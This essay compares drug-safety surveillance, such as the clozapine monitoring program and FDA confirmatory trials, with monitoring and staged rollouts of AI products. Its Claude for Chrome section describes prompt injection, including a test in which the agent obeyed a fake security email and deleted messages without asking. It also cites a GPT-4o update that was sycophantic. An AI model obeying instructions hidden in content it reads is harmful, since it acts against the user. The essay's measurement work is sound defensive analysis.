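The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will finish another study afterward. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) followed 614 such studies from 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, about a fifth hadn't started and just over half were complete.

The record is also poor for drugs that the FDA approves early on preliminary evidence of benefit. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that 104 of 278 such approvals since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had missed their original completion date. These trials mainly test whether a drug works, so the figures don't directly measure neglect of safety. Some of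 the trials were also too new for anyone to expect them to be finished.

Once a drug is on sale, the company has little incentive to run a study, which costs money, may bring bad news, and earns it nothing it doesn't already have. Late in 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval. An AI deployer could adopt the same rule. The audiobook company would have its tracing system running and staffed on the day it launched voice copying, instead of promising one for the next quarter.

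### Why the FDA ended the clozapine program

Strict conditions on a drug's release can also fail, as they did with clozapine. In 2015 the FDA merged six company registries for the drug into one. The website had technical faults, data didn't transfer properly, and callers waited a long time for help. The FDA feared that patients would lose their treatment, so it stopped enforcing parts of the program. According to the FDA's own *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), the program didn't function as intended for nine years.

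That gave the agency something close to an accidental experiment. Pharmacies could often supply the drug without confirming that the patient had been tested. The label recommended about four tests a month for the first six months, but patients typically had 2.1 in one set of insurance records and 3.1 in another. At most 10 percent of courses of treatment followed the schedule perfectly. Yet the FDA's studies found very few deaths. One followed 6,488 patients for up to 23 years, and two died from a shortage of white blood cells, according to de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori (2026), in *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed*.

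Most people who might have benefited from clozapine weren't getting it. The FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans had schizophrenia that other drugs didn't control, but just under 148,000 patients filled a clozapine prescription outside hospital in 2023. The briefing first said that full enforcement could delay or block treatment for more than 45,000 people a year. A correction by the FDA (2024) replaced this estimate with a count of 64,208 patients who had received the drug through exceptions to the rules. By either figure, tens of thousands of people avoided an interruption in treatment only because the program wasn't fully enforced.

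In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against requiring doctors to document blood tests for patients on clozapine and pharmacies to verify them, as PsychiatryOnline reported. The agency stopped expecting anyone to take part in the program on February 24, 2025, according to its *Information on Clozapine*, and the program formally ended on June 13. The FDA (2025) found that the risk remained, but that doctors understood it far better than in 1989 and the label was enough to manage it. The agency still recommends the same tests, but pharmacies no longer have to verify them before dispensing the drug.

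De Leon and colleagues try to calculate the harm such a link does. They take a 5 percent lifetime risk of suicide in schizophrenia and assume that clozapine prevents 80 percent of those deaths. On those figures, treating 10,000 more American patients would prevent 400 suicides and cause three deaths from lack of white blood cells. Both estimates are uncertain. The 80 percent is their reading of American and Finnish data, and the three deaths are based on patients who were still having blood tests, so fewer tests could mean more deaths. But even if clozapine prevented only a tenth as many suicides, it would still save far more lives than the three lost, at 40 per 10,000 patients.

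So far the change has had a modest effect. Preusch and colleagues found no sudden jump in new prescriptions, though the rate then rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 patients a month by April 2026. The share of patients on the drug rose only from 6 to 7 percent, and other causes may have contributed. Paperwork was evidently not the only thing that kept doctors from prescribing it.

The FDA dropped the rule after a public review of about twenty years of data, so its decision differs from erosion, in which a company loosens a condition without new evidence. But the review came very late. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* notes that most countries hadn't revised their rules in more than 35 years. A monitoring condition is easier to introduce than to remove, because registries include the patients it saves but not those who never got the drug.

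### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI deployers have a large advantage over drug makers in monitoring, because every request to a hosted model passes through their servers, whereas a drug company doesn't see its customers take the pills. If the audiobook company's customers copied 200,000 voices last month and 40 copies led to fraud complaints, the company can calculate the rate directly as 1 in 5,000, without using a reporting ratio. It can also refuse the next request within seconds. A hosted model is easier to withdraw, too. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, whereas a withdrawn painkiller may stay in bathroom cabinets for years.

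Blood tests show what clozapine is doing to a patient before it causes lasting damage, but the audiobook company only sees a clip leave its servers, not the phone call or bank transfer that follows. The company received 40 complaints, and if victims of voice fraud report as seldom as doctors report drug reactions, the true number of cases is more than 400. Complete records of use can make a deployer overconfident about how much of the harm it can see.

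Most AI harms also lack a measurable warning sign. In voice copying, the closest equivalent to a blood test is a recording of the speaker consenting, because the deployer can require it before making each voice. Hours of use might be a warning sign of emotional dependence on a chatbot, but many heavy users are fine. Natalizumab had no early warning sign either when it returned to the market, and at first its registry could be used for little more than counting cases.

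Drug surveillance is a better model for AI harms that nobody intends, such as dependence or bad medical advice, than for fraud and hacking, because attackers adapt to monitoring. A limit on the white blood cell count that worked in 1990 still works, since blood cells don't change to evade the test, but a fraudster who learns what a classifier looks for will change the wording. Attackers can also change identities. The British database of patients who must not be given clozapine again is effective because each patient has one identity, whereas somebody who loses an account with an AI company can open another, and an organized group can run thousands at once.

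AI products also change too fast for the slower methods. Natalizumab stayed the same molecule during the years it took for its risk to become clear, but a chatbot may go through a dozen versions in that time. If dependence takes two years to develop, nobody can tell which version caused it, and the company can't withdraw that version because it has already been replaced. Harms that appear sooner are easier to study. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect more conversations in a week than a drug registry collects check-ups in a decade, so even a version that lasts a month may produce enough cases.

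Finally, the law requires drug makers to pass reports of serious reactions to regulators, who pool them. The reporting ratio depends on this pooling because it compares one drug with all the others. AI companies mostly keep their incident data to themselves. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law require some reports, but only above high thresholds. A company can compare its new model with its old one, but no one can find out whether its chatbot is involved in more crises than its competitors' chatbots are.

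### AI tools in medicine

Most of the AI products that hospitals use to diagnose disease and predict risk seem not to have adopted the practices of drug safety, though they should have done so more than any other AI products. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the FDA. The figure doesn't show how many companies carry out their plans, or whether some hospitals monitor the tools on their own.

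These tools can get worse without anyone touching them. A hospital may buy a new scanner, take in older patients, or follow new guidelines, and the patterns that the model learned no longer fit. Doctors tend to check performance by hand and only now and then. Dolin and colleagues want to replace this with statistical tests that have known error rates. First the hospital tests whether its patients or data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that it chose beforehand:

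performance at launch − performance now > τ

Suppose a hospital's model was right 90 percent of the time at launch, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of three percentage points. The hospital checks 200 recent cases and finds that the model got 85 percent right. The drop exceeds the tolerance by two points, but with 200 cases the standard error is about 2.5 points (treating the 90 percent as exact), so chance could easily explain the excess. With 2,000 cases the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and the same result is strong evidence that the model has become worse. A hospital that checks too few cases will therefore keep finding nothing wrong, as a short drug trial does.

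Getting 2,000 checked cases is the hard part, because hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis late or never. If a model misses a tumor on a scan, the hospital may not find out for a year, or another hospital may find it. A model can also perform well on average while failing one group of patients. Dolin and colleagues exclude chatbots because they consider monitoring unsolved even for these simpler models. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that later turns out right or wrong, as a diagnostic tool's answer does.

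### Proposals and laws that would require monitoring

The most direct attempt to apply drug-safety surveillance to general AI is the October 2026 "Watchtower" proposal by Williams and Scurrell. They want bodies independent of the AI companies to evaluate products in three tiers. In the first, simulated users would probe a system continuously. In the second, human experts would investigate the findings. The third, adapted from pharmacovigilance, would monitor real use after launch.

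The third tier would compare users with others in their age group. A sudden rise in chat length might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among 14-year-olds, and an average over all users would hide that difference. The antibody test for natalizumab similarly revealed groups with very different risks that the overall rate had concealed. Under the proposal, regulators would also add up many minor reports before a catastrophe occurs, as happens with spontaneous reporting for drugs.

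The plan is untested, and Williams and Scurrell call its central categories hypotheses. They also concede that it would be hard to separate harm caused by AI from harm caused by other things in a person's life. The proposal gives little detail on how outsiders would access the conversations, which companies hold and customers consider private. Drug regulators solved a milder version of this problem with Sentinel, which analyzes data from many insurers and health systems.

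In Europe, Article 72 of the AI Act will require the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, roughly the company that puts it on the market, to collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must include a written plan for this monitoring in the system's technical documentation. The Act requires the monitoring to be proportionate to the risk but doesn't set a miss rate or a detection delay, so a company could comply with quite weak monitoring.

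The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It now begins on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as software that screens job applicants, and on August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. A general chatbot or a voice-copying feature usually falls into neither category, so its deployer won't need an Article 72 plan on either date.

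## Can a staged rollout replace holding back?

A staged rollout can replace holding back when the harm is common enough to show up in a small group, appears quickly, and ends when the deployer withdraws the feature. It works badly for rare harms, slow harms and deliberate misuse. It also needs monitoring from the first day, because a deployer that can't see harm among its first thousand users has no basis for expanding to ten thousand.

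### How a staged rollout works

The audiobook company could give voice copying to 1 percent of its customers on Monday, then to 5, 20 and 50 percent on the following days, and to everyone on Friday. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) uses this schedule as an example of how features could reach customers at Uber.

1. Choose a first group at random, and a control group of the same size that keeps the old version. Without the control group, the company can't tell whether a rise in complaints came from the feature or from a bad week.
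2. Choose what to measure. Uber's examples include the share of sessions in which the app crashes. For AI agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, suggest how often the agent breaks its constraints, how complete its logs are, and how often attacks on it succeed.
3. Set the limits that will stop the enlargement or trigger a rollback.
4. Run the stage for a fixed time and compare the two groups throughout.
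5. If a measure crosses its limit, stop or roll back, and investigate.
6. Otherwise, choose the size of the next group and return to step 4.

The company has to set the limits in step 3 before the launch, but they will partly be guesses. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from Swedish companies and agencies, also requires thresholds before each stage but treats them as provisional until the product is in real use.

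Zhao and colleagues compare three ways to set the size of the next group. The company can follow a fixed timetable, or calculate how many users it needs to detect a change of a given size. It can also start from the harm it is willing to risk. Let N be the number of people who will have had the feature by the end of the next stage, d the extra harm per person, C the total harm the company will tolerate, and R the accepted chance of exceeding it. The next group may be as large as this condition allows:

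P(N × d ≥ C, given the data so far) ≤ R

Suppose the audiobook company will tolerate 100 extra fraud victims and accepts a 10 percent chance of exceeding that number. If it is 90 percent sure that the feature causes at most one extra victim per 1,000 customers, N can be 100,000. If later data lower that bound to one per 10,000, N can be a million. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) likewise treats tolerable harm as a budget for the whole rollout.

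Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on data from a real rollout, altered to make one measure about 5 percent worse on average. Every method caught the change in at least 97 percent of trials. The risk method took 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for the slower fixed timetable, but it exceeded the tolerated loss in 12 percent of trials, slightly above its target of 10 percent.

### Why frequent checks can mislead

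A company that checks its results every day will sometimes see a difference between two groups that have exactly the same product. With the usual 5 percent threshold, a single check gives a false alarm one time in 20, and each further check raises the risk. Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2023) simulated thousands of such experiments in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*. The false alarm rate rose to 8 or 9 percent with two checks, about 12 or 13 percent with four, and 24 to 27 percent with twenty. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that, in theory, someone who keeps checking will always find a significant difference eventually.

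*Sequential testing* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The evidence is usually measured by a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature has no effect. For five checks, one common rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each one, compared with 0.05 for a single check. Another rule is very strict at first and loosens to about 0.04 by the last check (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*). In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the second rule kept false alarms near 5 percent even with twenty checks, but it increased the maximum sample size by about 5 percent.

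These rules need a planned number of checks. Johari and colleagues describe a method that lets companies check whenever they like. It calculates how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, and raises an alarm when that ratio reaches 20. If the feature has no effect, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses sequential tests on small first releases of its software and can stop a bad version automatically.

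For safety, a false all-clear is worse than a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues also simulated teams that ended an experiment as soon as the groups looked similar. With twenty checks, the chance of detecting a real effect fell from the planned 80 percent to about 30 percent. An audiobook company that goes to the next stage on the first day the fraud figures look fine would make the same mistake and miss most problems of the size it had designed the test to find.

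Staff can also undermine a good rule by ignoring it. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, applied stopping rules to about 2,000 experiments at Meta and cut their average length by 43 percent. But they warn that if a team ignores a signal to abandon a feature and keeps collecting data, the feature gets extra chances to pass. They want software to carry out the decision. Ciolino and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for medical trials, where they want the stopping limits to guide a board that weighs all the evidence. But a trial's board is independent, unlike a typical product team deciding on its own launch. An automatic stop seems the better default for the product team, which can still make a case for resuming.

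### The arithmetic of rare harms

If a new feature crashes the app in one session out of 50, the company will know within hours. Now suppose that a harm strikes once in 50,000 user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the feature for one week. A pilot with 1,000 users over four weeks covers 4,000 user-weeks, so the expected number of cases is 4,000/50,000 = 0.08. The chance of seeing even one is

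1 − e^(−0.08) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percent. The other 92 percent of the time, the pilot finishes without a single case and the harm is still there.

With a million users, the company should expect about 20 cases of harm in one week. If victims or their families report only 5 percent of cases, the company can expect one report, and there is a 37 percent chance (e^(−1)) that it receives none.

The table applies Uber's percentages to a product with 10 million users, but with a week for each stage.

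| Stage | Users that week | Expected cases so far | Expected reports so far | Chance of no report yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 12 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 20% | 2 million | 52 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 50% | 5 million | 152 | 7.6 | Under 0.1% |

A company that relies on reports will more likely than not have heard nothing when it decides to go from 5 to 20 percent. Zhao and colleagues note that in their system, too, the absence of an alert may only mean that the sample is too small. Better detection helps a great deal. If the audiobook company's own classifier caught half the cases, the company would expect to find one in the first week and six by the end of the second, and the chance of having found none by then would be about 1 in 400.

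The table's figures also hold only if reports arrive immediately. If a grandmother takes three weeks to realize she has been cheated and find out whom to tell, the feature will reach half of all customers before her complaint arrives. Each stage has to last longer than the detection delay, or the company will expand the rollout before it has the data from the current stage. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to everyone before it understood the problem.

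### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over time rather than giving one version to more users. In February, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the weights of a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases were meant to allow time for analyzing risks and benefits as the models grew.

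During those nine months OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, asked experts about uses it couldn't observe, and followed other groups' attempts to build the same thing. It also lent the larger versions to research partners. In November OpenAI reported what they had found:

- Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. OpenAI took the small last step as a reason to publish.
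- Researchers on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text.
- OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual misuse.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate in real use. By November, its detector was still missing one text in 20. OpenAI admitted that this was too many for the detector to work alone, but published the full model anyway. It had set time limits for the stages and said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plan, but it had never specified how much misuse or which findings would stop the rollout.

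The absence of misuse with a small, clumsy model was also weak evidence about a larger one, since OpenAI itself expected more misuse once the text became more reliable and coherent. And because OpenAI had published the weights each time, it couldn't have withdrawn a model after releasing it.

Critics mostly said the delay was futile. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, recounts how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Cohen and several others. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed defenders more than imitators, because such models were the best tools for detecting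 the text they generate. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much, but saw some value in the precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI is a member, called the release "a useful experiment".

The delay gave OpenAI's partners time to replace guesses about propaganda and credibility with measurements, without anyone having to publish the weights. But none of those measurements would have let OpenAI stop someone from misusing the model once the weights were public.

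### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's rollout of its agent for the Chrome browser is closer to the procedure at the start of this section, because the company expanded the group of users and could switch the agent off. The agent reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for the user. Its main danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a page or an email. In one test, the agent read an email, supposedly from the security team, with instructions to delete messages, and it deleted them without asking the user.

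Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports tests run before the pilot, with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new defenses and 11.2 percent with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the defenses cut the rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic blocked the agent from some kinds of site, such as financial services, and opened the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. It wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before widening access. The programmer Simon Willison gave the company credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

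The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and, for the last row, from the company's blog.

| Date | Who could use the agent | Attack success rate announced with that step |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None in the release notes |
| September 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | None in the release notes |
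| November 24 | All Max subscribers | About 1%, on a different test |
| December 18 | All paying subscribers (beta) | None in the release notes |
| August 26, 2026 | All paying subscribers (full release) | 0 to 0.3% for the newest models, on a harder test |

Anthropic increased the group tenfold after three weeks. It may well have had new results by then, but that day's release notes describe only new functions, including longer tasks that continue while the user is in another tab. Enlarging the group and adding functions to the agent on the same day also makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

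The 1 percent in November was measured against an automated attacker that had 100 tries in each test environment, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 11.2 percent. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* cites the improvement as a reason for opening the agent to all Max subscribers, but adds that 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk".

Nine months later, a new test showed how much that figure depended on the attacks used. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company retired an early test because none of its attacks still succeeded against the newest models. Professional testers supplied stronger attacks for the new one. Of the attacks that reached the November 2025 model, 16.7 percent succeeded, even with the best defenses of that month. With the 2026 defenses, no attack succeeded against three of the newer models,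 and 0.3 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated as low in severity. The agent clearly improved a great deal, but a deployer whose release condition was "launch at 1 percent" would have met it in November with a system that skilled attackers could still beat about one time in six.

A pilot of 1,000 people couldn't have revealed that gap by itself, because criminals have little reason to plant attacks in web pages to reach so few victims. Suppose one user in 1,000 encounters an attack each week. The pilot group would encounter about four attacks in four weeks, and if 11.2 percent of attacks succeed, there is a 62 percent chance that all four would fail. With a million users, the same rates would produce about 112 successful attacks a week, and the larger group would probably attract more attackers too.

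The pilot was better suited to showing what ordinary people ask a browser agent to do and where the defenses get in their way. Anthropic said its own staff couldn't reproduce that kind of use. Attack tests can also miss flaws in the extension itself, because they mostly measure whether the model can be tricked. In March 2026, three months after all paying subscribers had got access, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in the extension that could have let any website send the agent instructions as if the user had typed them.

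### Where stages fail

Vetted users are rarely the people who cause harm. Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing sensitive, which protected the testers but excluded both likely abusers and the people they would most want to target. A fraudster won't join a pilot that checks identities, or will behave until the checks end. A randomly chosen first group represents misuse better, because 1 percent of customers should include about 1 percent of the fraudsters, but the company has to accept that some of them will succeed. Limiting the number of users also doesn't limit the number of victims, since one account with a voice-cloning tool can call thousands of people.

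The first group can also differ from later ones for innocent reasons. Zhao and colleagues warn about features that a company tests in a couple of cities and then releases in every city. Similarly, a company might pilot a chatbot in English and then launch it in forty languages in which the classifiers work less well.

Slow harms, such as emotional dependence, take longer to appear than a rollout stage lasts, since few companies will run one for a year. A deployer can keep comparing the first group with a small control group that still doesn't have the feature. That may eventually reveal the harm, but by then nearly everyone will have been exposed to it.

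Some harms appear only when many people use a capability. A tool that writes job applications helps the first thousand applicants and does little harm, but when every applicant uses it, employers receive ten times as many letters and stop reading them. Voice copying could weaken trust in phone calls in the same way, and no pilot would show this because people have no reason to doubt a familiar voice while only a few strangers can fake one. Comparing users with a control group doesn't help, since the harm affects both groups.

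Finally, one leak can end the containment. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with partners under a legal agreement, and a single leaked copy would have made the remaining stages pointless. Even when the model stays on the deployer's servers, rolling back the release or closing a stolen account doesn't take back what the thief has already made with the model, such as a working cyberattack.

### Who should get access first?

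When a capability is too dangerous to release to a random sample of users, the first stage is often trusted access, which may be unfair. The organizations a deployer trusts tend to be large. They get months to secure their systems, train their staff and build products before smaller competitors can try the model, and a small-town hospital with no security team waits longest. The deployer also gains the power to decide which of its customers get this head start.

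The usual reply is that defenders need a head start. A defender has to find and fix every serious flaw and then get users to install the fixes, while an attacker has to find only one. If both get the same tool on the same day, the attacker will usually finish first. Anthropic limited its release of Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. Cohen's complaint about GPT-2 partly supports the argument, since he wanted people building detectors to have the model early.

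The reply is strong when the early users' work protects everyone else. For example, a company that repairs a web browser also protects hospitals that install the update. The reply is much weaker when a bank uses the model to repair its own private systems, and it hardly applies to a general improvement in writing or coding, where early access is mostly a commercial advantage. This suggests choosing the first users by how many other people their repairs would protect, which would put some volunteers who maintain widely used free software ahead of very large companies. It also suggests announcing when the head start will end.

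*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the deployer, decide who gets early access to a model. Its main argument is that a wider mix of early users would uncover more of the ways people might use the model. The board would also protect outside auditors, who may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the company they criticize can take away their access.

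## How good must the monitoring be before release?

Monitoring is good enough when the harm that gets past it, or happens before anyone reacts, is small enough to accept. The acceptable miss rate depends on how severe the harm is and how many people use the capability, so a classifier that suits one product can be far too weak for another.

### Five things to measure

The audiobook company promised to launch voice copying once it could trace any clip to an account and close that account the same day. It could keep that promise and still miss nearly every fraud, because the promise doesn't limit how many fraudulent clips go unnoticed. A fuller condition would quantify five things.

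| Measure | Meaning | What the audiobook company could require |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of use that the monitoring can see | Every clip, including those made through other companies' apps |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases it fails to flag | At most 10% of fraudulent clips |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless cases it flags | At most 1 in 10,000 harmless clips sent to staff |
| Detection delay | Time from the first harm until the company knows and can act | At most 24 hours |
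| Power to act | What staff can do about a confirmed case, and how fast | Close any account within an hour, on any day of the week |

The share of fraud a company finds is its monitoring coverage multiplied by its classifier's detection rate. If a fifth of fraudulent clips come from other firms' apps that the company can't see into, and its classifier misses 10 percent of the rest, the company finds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the fraud. If it quoted only the classifier's result, it would claim 90 percent. Fraudsters who notice the gap will also move to the apps the company can't see into.

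A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a classifier that flagged every clip would have a miss rate of zero. A classifier usually gives each clip a score, and the company flags clips that reach a cutoff it chooses. A lower cutoff catches more fraud but also flags more legitimate clips, such as those made by thriller writers.

### Why the tolerable miss rate depends on severity and scale

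Let N be the number of weekly users, h the share of them who misuse the capability in a given week, and m the miss rate. If the monitoring covers all use, N × h × m cases go undetected each week. A deployer that will accept at most T undetected cases a week therefore needs

m ≤ T/(N × h)

Suppose one user in 100,000 misuses the capability each week. The table compares a moderate harm, where the deployer accepts ten undetected cases a week, with a serious harm, where it accepts one a year.

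| Weekly users | Misuses a week | Tolerable miss rate, moderate harm | Tolerable miss rate, grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 10 million | 100 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1% | 0.002% |

With a million users and a moderate harm, the deployer could do without detection. With 100 million users and a grave harm, it can miss at most one case in 50,000, which is almost certainly beyond any classifier of open-ended conversation. The deployer would then have to block the harmful use, admit fewer people, or wait.

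Letting T grow with the product is reasonable for a medicine, since a hundred times as many users also get a hundred times the benefit. The tolerable miss rate would then stay the same at every size. Scaling T this way is much less reasonable for voice fraud, whose victims get no benefit, and it fails for a harm so large that a single case would outweigh the product's whole value.

Misuse that the monitoring catches still does harm until somebody acts on it. Suppose 100 fraudsters each make 20 calls a day. The company stops 90 of them after two days, and the other 10 carry on for a month. The caught fraudsters make 3,600 calls and the missed ones make 6,000. Halving the miss rate would prevent 2,800 of these calls, while cutting the delay from two days to one hour would prevent about 3,500. A company that is struggling to improve its classifier may therefore prevent more harm by hiring a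 night shift to respond faster.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults from December. OpenAI missed that date, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and in March postponed it indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI doesn't seem to have set one since.

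The release condition was mainly about users' age. When critics asked how OpenAI would keep children out, the company told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict whether a user is over or under 18. The system is a classifier that uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the hours it is active, the topics of conversation, and the age the user gave.

Unusually, outsiders learned a miss rate in this case. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a Decoder article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the age estimator at times mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so up to 12 million of them could have passed as adults.

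That figure is an upper bound, because many of the 100 million give their real age when they sign up, so OpenAI can treat them as minors regardless of the estimator's result, and many others would never try to open an erotic chat. If 20 million claimed to be adults, the estimator missed 12 percent of those, and one in ten of those it missed used the feature, the result would be 240,000 minors a week, which is still a lot for a feature whose release depends on keeping them out. These shares are guesses, and the calculation assumes that teenagers who lie about their age are no harder to classify than the rest. The estimator might well miss more than 12 percent of them, especially once they learn which signals it uses.

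OpenAI could have lowered the miss rate by treating more doubtful accounts as belonging to minors, but that would have misclassified more adults. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, roughly 900 million of them adults, so each percentage point of false alarms would affect about nine million adults. They can correct the mistake by proving their age to an outside verification service, which requires handing over personal information.

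The Next Web (2026) gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10 percent across all users. It is close to the 12 percent figure but nearly useless as a release condition, because it combines errors on minors with errors on adults. If a tenth of users are minors, a system that classified everyone as an adult would have an error rate of only 10 percent while letting every minor through. The company has to report the two error rates separately.

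### A harm that age checks don't measure

OpenAI briefed its advisory council on well-being and AI about ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They expected minors to get around the age checks and argued that AI erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on the chatbot. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* describes the council as furious.

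Perfect age checks would not prevent dependence, because adults can become dependent too. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's own employees worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and erotic chats displacing real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes that lacked consent or involved children. An error-free age estimator would have met the condition about age but would not have measured any of these harms.

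OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this argument. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. That adds a second condition besides age, but OpenAI hasn't announced what result would allow a launch. The company also had other reasons to stop. Investors had raised concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and earlier in March the company had said it wanted to focus on other products.

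A deployer should list the harms it expects before it chooses what to measure, and set a monitoring requirement for each. Some of them will have no good measure yet. For dependence on a chatbot, the company could at least track how many users spend more time on it month after month and survey a sample of them about their lives offline, though neither would show that the chatbot was the cause.

### The tests of ChatGPT for Teens

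OpenAI did launch ChatGPT for Teens, which relies on the same age estimator and began rolling out on August 18, 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the product is the default for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone the estimator judges to be under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child's chats suggest suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder.

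*ChatGPT for Teens*, published on October 7 by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute tested it with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. ChatGPT generally refused sexual role-play and didn't give instructions for self-harm. The problems were mostly in noticing danger and telling somebody, and the results bear on all five measures.

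**Coverage.** Parents get alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. Testers also opened accounts giving their age as 19 and wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

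*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the estimator is designed to wait for several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some weaker protections. Seven days was therefore too short to prove that the estimator would never have worked. Waiting for more than one signal is sensible, since an adult may type "I'm 13" as a joke, but two weeks is a long time for a child in trouble to go undetected. Adult mode could avoid this particular delay by staying locked until the estimator reaches a decision, much as pharmacies withheld clozapine until the blood test came back.

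Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT offered one in 77 percent of these cases before the launch and 74 percent after it. The drop is about six prompts and may be due to chance, but both results are well below the 95 percent that the institute requires. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered a resource in 88 percent of cases both before and after the launch.

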